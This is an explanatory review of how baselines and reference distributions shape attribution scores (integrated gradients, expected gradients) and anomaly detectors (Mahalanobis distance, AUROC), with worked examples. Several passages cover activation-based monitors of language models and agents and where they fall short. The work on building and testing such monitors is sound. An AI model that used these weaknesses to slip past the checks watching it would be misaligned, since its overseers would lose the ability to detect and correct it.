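# Baselines and Reference Distributions in Interpretability and Anomaly Detection

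## What a baseline is and how anomaly scores use one

A baseline is a reference that researchers compare a model's input, internal state or output against. Many interpretability methods depend on one, as do detectors that flag unusual inputs or behavior. The numbers these methods produce, such as a pixel's contribution of 0.3 to the output or an internal state's distance of 3 units from normal, are relative to the chosen baseline. A different baseline can change them, sometimes enough to reverse the conclusion.

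The models discussed here are neural networks, mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. An image classifier turns pixels into a score for each of its categories. A language model turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, the activation at one layer for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they can describe activations in terms of directions and distances.

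### Contrast and rarity

Researchers use baselines for two kinds of comparison. A contrast measures how the model's output for an input differs from its output for the baseline. For a model $f$, input $x$ and baseline $b$, the contrast is $f(x) - f(b)$, and an attribution method divides this difference among the input's features. A rarity judgement estimates how unlikely an input or activation is under a reference distribution, which is a baseline made up of a whole distribution. In practice, researchers use a dataset sampled from that distribution.

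An input's rarity does not determine how far the model's output is from its output on the baseline. A loan application may be ordinary among applications and still get a score far from the baseline's, while a photograph with a strange border may be extremely rare and get the same classifier output as the baseline.

Psychologists who study explanation say that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one. Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to machine learning in *The Explanation Game*. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it only with essays that got an A-.

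They also describe a model, trained on data from the lending company Lending Club, that gave a high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the application was compared with all applications, whose average default score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When it was compared with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts received the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. Someone who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that income played no part in the rejection.

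For rarity, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that an anomaly "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They make this exact by taking normality to be a probability distribution with density $p^+$. The anomalies are then the points where the density is at or below some threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

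Whether an observation is anomalous depends on $p^+$, the distribution of normal data. A daily mean temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but unremarkable in the Antarctic. The spread of the distribution matters as much as its centre. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) gives the example of an instrument that reads 105 when the true value should be 100. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 105 or higher should occur less than once in three million measurements. If the standard deviation were 5, about one reading in six would be that high.

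### Three kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is a single input, such as an all-black image for an image classifier or an empty string for a model that rates the sentiment of text. Integrated gradients, which scores input features by tracking how the model's output changes between a baseline and the actual input, normally uses a single-input baseline.

Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and fix a value inside the network. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, then measure how the output changes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, apply this to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They estimate how far a language model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would shift if each head's activation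 took its mean value. The mean is computed from a dataset, but it is a single fixed value that perhaps no real text would produce. Similarly, some attribution methods compare a prediction with the model's average prediction, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no input with that output. For example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1 can have an average of 0.5.

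The third kind is a distribution. A contrast can use one by averaging over many reference inputs, but a rarity judgement needs one because a single point has no spread to measure rarity against. The distribution is seldom known, so researchers estimate it from data. Ruff and colleagues warn that this data may contain unnoticed anomalies, such as readings from an industrial machine that had already begun to wear out, which are then treated as normal.

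Two explanation methods can share a baseline and still disagree, because they can differ in other choices. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analyses 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features. Some substitute a neutral value for the missing feature, some average over a distribution of values, and some train separate models without it. The paper treats this removal rule as a separate choice from which model behaviour to explain and how to summarise each feature's influence.

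Building an anomaly detector similarly involves separate choices of a reference distribution, a score for how far a point lies from it, and a threshold above which the detector flags the point. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the reference distribution alone does not determine which points are flagged. Suppose the distribution is known perfectly and the detector should accept 95% of normal data. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the distribution. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one such region is the interval from -1.96 to 1.96, and another is everything below 1.64. A third is everything except a narrow band reaching about 0.06 either side of zero, and a detector that accepts this region flags points at the centre of the curve.

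The usual way out is to call low-density points anomalous, as in the formula for $\mathcal{A}$ above. But density depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function $f$ re-describes the data, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so it falls wherever $f$ stretches the space and rises wherever $f$ squeezes it. Under weak assumptions, Le Lan and Dinh note, some such function makes the density completely flat. No point is then more anomalous than any other, although the new description holds the same information as the old one. Nobody would pick those coordinates for a detector, and the result is no proof that density scores fail in practice. It does mean that picking a representation is part of picking the score. Each layer of a network represents the same input differently, and a detector that reads layer 10 may rank inputs differently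 from one that reads layer 20, with the same reference dataset behind both.

### Mahalanobis distance

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 after work on comparing skull measurements. It summarises the reference distribution by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table that holds each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The distance of an activation $z$ is

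$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

With a single coordinate, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so the reading of 105 above lies at distance 5 when the noise has standard deviation 1. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) uses this formula, while *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) leaves out the square root. Both versions rank points in the same order, but a threshold of 2 on the distance becomes a threshold of 4 on its square.

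Johnston and colleagues, for example, build a baseline from a language model's activations. They run the model on trusted examples, where they assume it behaves normally, and compute the mean and covariance of the activations at each layer. They then measure how far each new input's activations lie from that mean.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, $(3, 0)$, and the reference has mean $(0, 0)$, a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and no correlation. The distance is $3/1 = 3$. If the reference instead has mean $(2, 0)$ and standard deviations of 2 and 1, again with no correlation, the activation lies one unit from the mean along a coordinate whose standard deviation is 2, so the distance is $1/2 = 0.5$. A detector with a threshold of 2 flags the activation under the first reference but not under the second, even though the network's computation is the same in both cases.

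Correlation has an equally large effect. Let both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the point $(1, 1)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is $0.2/0.19 \approx 1.05$, and the distance is about 1.03. For $(1, -1)$, the squared distance is $3.8/0.19 = 20$, and the distance is about 4.47. Both points are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, about 1.41, and each coordinate is one standard deviation out. Checking one coordinate at a time would therefore miss that the combination in $(1, -1)$ is unusual. The reference data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal through $(1, 1)$ and only 0.1 along the diagonal through $(1, -1)$, and the formula divides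 by those variances. As *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* explains, directions in which the reference data vary little get the most weight.

This weighting makes the score most sensitive to errors in the estimated variance along directions where the variance is small. With fewer reference examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and researchers have to restrict the calculation to directions in which the reference data vary. The mean can also be a misleading baseline. If the reference activations form one cluster around $(-5, 0)$ and another around $(5, 0)$, the empty spot halfway between them has a distance of zero, the most normal score possible.

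### False positive rate and AUROC

A detector flags an example when its distance exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal examples it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of anomalies it flags. In two dimensions, if the reference distribution is a bell curve (a Gaussian), the share of normal points beyond distance $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$. A threshold of 2 gives a false positive rate of 13.5%, and a threshold of about 2.45 lowers it to 5%.

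These figures do not hold in more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh cite a theorem that most of a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from its centre. For 4,096 dimensions that distance is 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every normal example. Real activations are also not Gaussian, so it is more practical to set the threshold from data. One can score a set of normal examples held back from the fitting and, for a false alarm rate of 5%, use the score that 5% of them exceed. The best rate depends on the use. Ruff and colleagues would accept more false alarms in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, than in monitoring systems that process large amounts of data.

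Researchers often want to judge a score without committing to a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains this area in medical terms as the chance that a randomly drawn patient with the disease scores above a randomly drawn healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three normal examples score 0.5, 1 and 2, and two anomalies score 1.5 and 3. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

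AUROC lets researchers compare different scores while keeping the reference fixed. Johnston and colleagues used the same trusted data to test the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on the language model Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 and 0.762. The two detectors' results across datasets and layers had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of score made fairly little difference in these tests.

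A monitor with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm, because AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, including ones of 40% or 60% that nobody would tolerate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that read the activations of language-model agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the cases it was meant to catch when its threshold was set for a false positive rate of at most 5%.

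A high AUROC also doesn't measure how well a detector works on inputs outside the evaluation set, because it is an average over pairs of normal examples and anomalies from that set. For example, suppose the correlated reference above is Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC above 0.9999 if every anomaly in the evaluation set is at $(1, -1)$, but only 0.41, worse than guessing, if every anomaly is at $(1, 1)$.

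In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance on its activations to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537. The network had not learned features that separate dogs from cats, so the detector scored the dogs as normal.

The same problem appears in medicine on a larger scale. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pools 34 reports and finds an average AUROC of 0.913, but its 95% prediction interval for a new clinical setting runs from 0.660 to 0.983. Performance varies between settings partly because the mix of patients differs. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* explains that a different mix can change a model's performance even when each predictor's relationship to the outcome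 stays the same.

Detectors with the same AUROC on familiar data can also perform differently on other data. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compares how well probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internals, predict whether the model's answer is correct. A probe on the model's hidden state and a probe on its attention heads both reached an AUROC of 0.87 on data like their training data. On other data, the attention-head probe fell to 0.74 and the hidden-state probe to 0.62.

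## Integrated gradients with a single baseline input

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients as a replacement for attribution scores that use only the gradient at the input. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly.

### Saturation and the straight path

The gradient at the input can be zero even for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one feature:

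$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the feature's gradient score is also 0, even though moving the feature from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Researchers call this levelling off saturation, and it also happens in large image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee followed a classifier's output as they gradually changed a baseline image into a photograph. The output for the correct class rose quickly at first and then hardly changed.

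Integrated gradients gets around saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. It follows the straight path $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, the point $\alpha = 0.3$ is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(x' + \alpha(x - x')) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

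Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output on the left and a sum with one term per feature on the right. Each term is that feature's integrated gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

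In the one-feature example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The gradient averages 0.5, so the feature's score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole change in output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They recommend using completeness to check for numerical errors, and adding points if the scores don't add up to the difference in outputs. This check can't detect a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

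### The same total with different shares

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which averages 1.5 along the path, so $x_1$ scores $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient for $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which averages 1, so $x_2$ scores $3 \times 1 = 3$. The same calculation with other baselines gives different scores:

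| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

With the baseline $(0, 3)$, $x_2$ already has its final value, so its score is zero. With $(4, 0)$, $x_1$ falls from 4 to 2 along the path, which lowers the product, so its score is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output. All four baselines meet that condition, but $x_1$'s share of the output still ranges from −50% to 100%.

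The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. An older method from economics switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, averages over the possible orders and attributes 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

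They argued for the straight path using axioms, which are rules that any reasonable attribution should obey. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that the axioms lead to a unique method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. These results strengthen the case for the formula, but the user still has to choose the baseline $x'$.

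The same gap appears when researchers apply the formula between a network's layers. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that only the straight path behaves sensibly when one changes the coordinates used to describe activations. The post considers zero and the dataset mean as baselines, which are also options for ablation inside a model, and acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose. One problem with the mean is that passing one layer's average activation through the next layer generally doesn't produce that next layer's average. A commenter on the post doubted that attributions should satisfy completeness at all.

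### Black pixels and blood sugar

For images, the usual baseline is all black. When Sturmfels and colleagues used it with the image classifier Inception V4 on a photograph of a killer whale, the black parts of the animal got almost no credit. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel, so the score is zero however strongly the classifier responds to that pixel. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

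They also give a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, even if it is the reason the model rated the patient high-risk.

With a black baseline, much of the score accumulates in images that are still nearly black, because a classifier's output often saturates early on the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological" and points out that this part of the path can lie outside the network's training data, where training does not constrain the gradients.

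Sturmfels and colleagues consider four alternative baselines. The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel value as far from the original as the permitted range allows, so dark values go to the maximum and bright ones to zero. No pixel can then match its baseline. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, which still contains a lot of information about the original and so is a poor substitute for a missing image.

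A blurred copy of the photograph is a baseline closer to what people mean by missing information, but it biases attributions towards fine detail. In a patch of clear sky, each pixel is nearly the same as the average of its neighbours, so blurring hardly changes it and it receives little attribution. Pixels along an edge change more and can receive higher attributions.

The uniform baseline sets each pixel to a random value from the permitted range. This avoids favouring a colour or a level of detail, but some random values will fall close to the original ones, and those pixels will lose their credit. The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph itself and has the same problem. It also requires choosing a noise level. If the noise is very weak, the baseline is almost the photograph, and there may be little difference in output to divide among the pixels.

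Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces the artifacts caused by any single baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several methods that do this, including expected gradients, which takes its baselines from a dataset.

### Deleting pixels to compare baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues show that choosing a baseline because its attribution map highlights the right object can mislead. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, which they had altered so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label. The network reached over 99% accuracy and relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a map that traced the digit and looked more convincing than the correct map, which highlighted the corner.

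They therefore compared baselines with ablation tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. For each baseline, they ranked the pixels by score, deleted the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. They took a steeper fall as a sign of a better ranking. To delete a pixel, they replaced it with either a mean value or its own blurred value.

Baselines drawn from the training images and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers deleted pixels by blurring them, using the same width of blur as in that baseline. When they deleted a box around the centre of each map's highlighted area, all the baselines performed about the same, only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because objects in photographs tend to be near the middle.

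The good result for blurring points to a circularity. An ablation test needs a replacement value for each deleted pixel, and choosing one is the same problem as choosing a baseline, so the test tends to favor the baseline that matches its replacement values. For example, take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$, where the output is 8. If deletion means setting a feature to zero, deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and deleting $x_2$ lowers it by 5, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives these same scores, $(3, 5)$. Now suppose the features' averages are 0 and 4, and deletion means substituting the average. Deleting $x_1$ still lowers the output by 3, but deleting $x_2$ lowers it by only 1, so the best ranking puts $x_1$ first. Integrated gradients gives these scores, $(3, 1)$, when its baseline is the average.

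In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove results of this kind for linear models in general. Integrated gradients is among the best possible methods when deletion sets pixels to zero, while plain gradients and a smoothed version of them are the best when deletion adds uniform noise. They also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the ranking changed substantially with the replacement value.

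They found more stable rankings with the reverse test, called Insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. However, 80% of the Insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that the test mainly rewards methods for quickly making the image resemble the training data, whichever replacement value it started from. Stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that the test measures the right thing.

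Retraining solves part of the problem. In a test called ROAR, researchers also delete the top-scoring pixels from the training images and train a new network, which can learn that the replacement value carries no information. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this test has a weakness too. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, an accurate attribution will single out that feature. But a new network trained without that feature can use the other and perform almost as well, which makes the accurate attribution look wrong.

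### The spectral path and DiffID

Later methods have changed the path as well as the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the input image and the baseline into components. The largest components tend to hold broad shapes, and the smallest hold fine texture and noise. The spectral path adds the largest components first, whereas the straight path adds them all at the same rate. This preserves completeness while reducing how much the erratic gradients caused by fine detail contribute to the scores.

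Kim and colleagues evaluate the result with DiffID, the area under the Insertion curve minus the area under the Deletion curve. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes both tests. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, Insertion adds them first to a blank image, and both track the network's output for the class. A good ranking makes the output fall fast under Deletion, giving a small area, and rise fast under Insertion, giving a large one, so a higher DiffID is better. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, on ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18, ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline gets $0.256 - 0.097 = 0.159$, and the spectral version with the same baseline gets $0.380 - 0.038 = 0.342$.

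A separate experiment on 500 samples varied the baseline and included guided integrated gradients, whose path changes the features with the smallest gradients first.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

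Ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, scores nearly twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a black one. The spectral path outscores it by 0.189 with the black (zero) baseline, 0.053 with the mean baseline and 0.010 with the blurred baseline. With the mean baseline, the guided path outscores both. Most of the paper's main comparisons between paths use the black baseline, which gives the spectral path its largest advantage over the straight one.

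Kim and colleagues take the small range in the last row as a sign that the spectral path is robust to the choice of baseline. The benchmark score is steady, but the attributions can still change, because DiffID uses only the order of the pixels and different orders can get the same score. In the product example, $x_2$ ranks first with the baseline $(1, 0)$ and $x_1$ ranks first with $(0, 3)$. If the test deletes a feature by setting it to zero, deleting either one takes the output from 6 to 0, and inserting either one alone leaves it at 0. The two rankings therefore get identical DiffID scores, although $x_2$'s share of the output is 75% with the first baseline and zero with the second. Neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information, so something similar could easily happen in photographs.

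The reverse inference is safer because if the test stays the same and the score changes, at least some rankings must have changed, as they did for ordinary integrated gradients. To check whether the spectral attributions are stable, one would have to compare the maps directly, for example by correlating the pixel ranks that the three baselines produce for each photograph.

Kim and colleagues say that their argument for the path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions, and they support it with other tests. The spectral version did best on ROAR with a set of small images and on a test of whether the map's peak falls on the object, where it averaged 0.669 against 0.648 for the runner-up. The second test deletes nothing, so it avoids the circularity of deletion tests, but it assumes that the network relies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues had found that, for one photograph of a cabbage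 butterfly, the leaf under the insect also contributed to the classification.

### Absence, neutrality and the resting heart

The original defence of the black image, by Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from how people assign blame. When we say that something caused an outcome, they argue, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. A baseline should therefore convey "a complete absence of signal". An output near zero isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that image were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, traces of the microscope could appear in the attributions. A black image contains no objects, so whatever the attribution map highlights must come from the photograph.

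On this view, black pixels should get no credit, because a missing feature shouldn't count as important. The argument works when black means that nothing is there, but it fails for the killer whale, where black is the animal's colour. Images that look empty to people also may not act as empty inputs to a network. Picard and colleagues filled whole images with common replacement values and found that the classifier still confidently predicted some category for most of these images.

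In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) instead define a good baseline by the network's response. For a network that chooses between two classes, they recommend a point on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. Of the boundary points within the range of the training data, it should be the one closest to the input. A path from a more distant point may cross the boundary several times and pick up gradients from parts of the boundary that have little to do with the input. In their experiments, the scores were all positive with the closest point and mixed in sign with distant ones.

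This makes the signs easier to read, but for a linear classifier it also removes most of the information about the individual input. The shortest line from an input to the boundary runs parallel to the weights $w$, so $x_i - x'_i$ is proportional to $w_i$ and the score is proportional to $w_i^2$. With weights of 2 and 1, the first feature gets 80% of the total for every input. Morasso and colleagues advise looking at the difference from the baseline and the average gradient separately, which recovers some of the information lost in their product. Their tests used only synthetic data, including simulated brain images. For real photographs, the closest boundary point might be an imperceptibly altered copy of the input, like the doctored microscope that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against.

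Absence is harder to represent in medical signals, because zero can be an ordinary measurement. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject the all-zero baseline, arguing that no physiological condition produces such a recording. The closest clinical equivalent is a flat line, which isn't neutral because it suggests cardiac arrest or a loose electrode. They also rescaled each recording to run from 0 to 1, so an all-zero input in their data would be a flat line at the bottom of the scale, not at zero volts.

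Getnet and colleagues use a resting ECG as the baseline because cardiologists judge changes against one. If the resting recording starts at a different point in the heartbeat from the target, the formula compares a peak with a trough and produces spurious scores. To prevent this, they shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat and keep the position that best matches the target.

They tested this on a network that recognises seven activities, from sitting to running, with 98.5% accuracy from the ECGs of 54 people. The parts of the heartbeat around the P and T waves, the small waves before and after the main spike, scored highest, while the spike itself consistently scored low. The researchers find this plausible because exercise alters the small waves more. This result would also be expected from the choice of baseline, because any part of the heartbeat that looks the same at rest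 and during exercise has a difference near zero and gets little credit, even if the network's interpretation of the rest depends on it. The resting baseline works well for finding what distinguishes walking from sitting, but a recording of someone sitting would differ so little from it that there would be almost nothing to explain.

The meaning of zero can also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) study a network that detects depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They rescale each of the 19 channels by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An all-zero input then represents a two-second segment in which every channel stays at its mean, not a missing recording.

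Using an average as the baseline can hide the importance of variables whose values are close to that average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a much simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection, with the system's mean state as the baseline. All three variables appear unimportant near the centre of the system's range, where its state is close to the mean. The paper considers it an advantage that an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked. It also warns that in systems with many variables the mean is often a state that never occurs, so a network trained on real states may have had no similar examples.

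## Averaging attributions over a reference distribution

A black baseline hides the importance of black pixels, and an average baseline hides the importance of average values. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients to avoid depending on any one input. The method draws many baselines from a dataset, computes integrated gradients from each and averages the results. If $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ is feature $i$'s integrated gradient with baseline $x'$, and $D$ is the distribution of the data, then

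$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\right]$$

A black pixel can now get credit, because most photographs in the dataset have some other colour in that position.

Following a full path from every baseline would be slow. Erion and colleagues instead draw a random baseline and one random point on its path, and average over many draws. They needed the speed because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise image classifiers whose attributions differed sharply between neighbouring pixels.

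They also compared the method with ordinary integrated gradients on synthetic data, using 18 benchmark measures. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, mostly by 1% to 3%. The measures replace features with their means, with resampled values or with values estimated from the other features. All these replacements come from the data, so the tests may favour a baseline that also comes from the data, just as deleting pixels by blurring favoured a blurred baseline.

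Averaging replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a distribution. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" In the earlier product example, $x_1$ scores 3.75 out of 6 with an equal mix of the baselines $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, but zero with an equal mix of $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. Anh (2025) objects that expected gradients treats all baselines as equally relevant, and proposes weighting them.

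### Background events in particle physics

Physicists looking for new particles can use ordinary collisions as a natural reference distribution, because they want to know what distinguishes a rare signal from them. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated collisions to separate a hypothetical pair of heavy quarks from ten known background processes. An all-zero baseline makes little sense for this data because some of the measurements can never be zero, and an angle of zero is a specific direction.

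They therefore averaged attributions over 200 background events, 20 from each process. To compare baselines, they retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features. The rankings from background events gave better accuracy than the ranking from the all-zero baseline until the networks had about 15 features, by which point performance had levelled off. This is good evidence that averaging over background events finds useful features, but weaker evidence about the original network because, as with ROAR, the network was retrained.

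Bardhan and colleagues also weighted the ten processes by how often they occur in real collisions. Networks retrained using the resulting feature ranking did only slightly better, but the ranking itself changed noticeably. The masses of certain particle jets, which do little to separate signal from background, were among the top five features with the all-zero baseline and with equal weights, but ranked much lower with realistic weights.

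Using real events as baselines also avoids the problem with averages in the geoscience example, where the mean state of a complex system may never occur. But points on the path between a real baseline and the input can still be unrealistic. For example, the midpoint of the straight line between a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 is an image of both digits superimposed. A network's accuracy on real data doesn't guarantee sensible attributions either. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* computes reference attributions directly from the Lorenz-63 equations and compares them with those of a network that forecasts the system almost perfectly. The two sets of attributions could differ most where the network's forecasts were best.

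### Canonical Integrated Gradients

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, proposes a general rule for choosing the distribution. The paper starts from a form that covers all the methods so far:

$$A_{Q,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}\left[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\right]$$

For a single baseline, $Q$ puts all its weight on one input. For expected gradients, $Q$ is the data distribution. By completeness, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over $Q$:

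$$\sum_i A_{Q,i}(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}[f(x')]$$

Hentschel argues that an explanation should show why the model predicts $f(x)$ rather than a neutral prediction $f_0$. The neutral prediction is the best constant guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. For house prices it is the average price, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class. Sundararajan and colleagues had instead advised choosing a baseline with an output near zero.

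Many inputs can produce the neutral prediction. A small house in an expensive neighbourhood and a large one in a cheap neighbourhood might both have an average predicted price. The canonical $Q$ is the data distribution restricted to these inputs. Few real inputs will have exactly the neutral prediction, so the method gives each input $x_j$ in the dataset a weight that depends on its gap $r_j = f(x_j) - f_0$:

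$$q_j \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_j/\tau)^2\right)$$

The bandwidth $\tau$ sets how quickly an input's weight falls as the gap between its prediction and $f_0$ grows. An input with a gap of $\tau$ gets 61% of the weight of a perfectly neutral input, and one with a gap of $3\tau$ gets about 1%. Hentschel suggests a small value of $\tau$, such as the fifth percentile of the absolute gaps. A final step adjusts the weights as little as possible to make the weighted average prediction exactly $f_0$.

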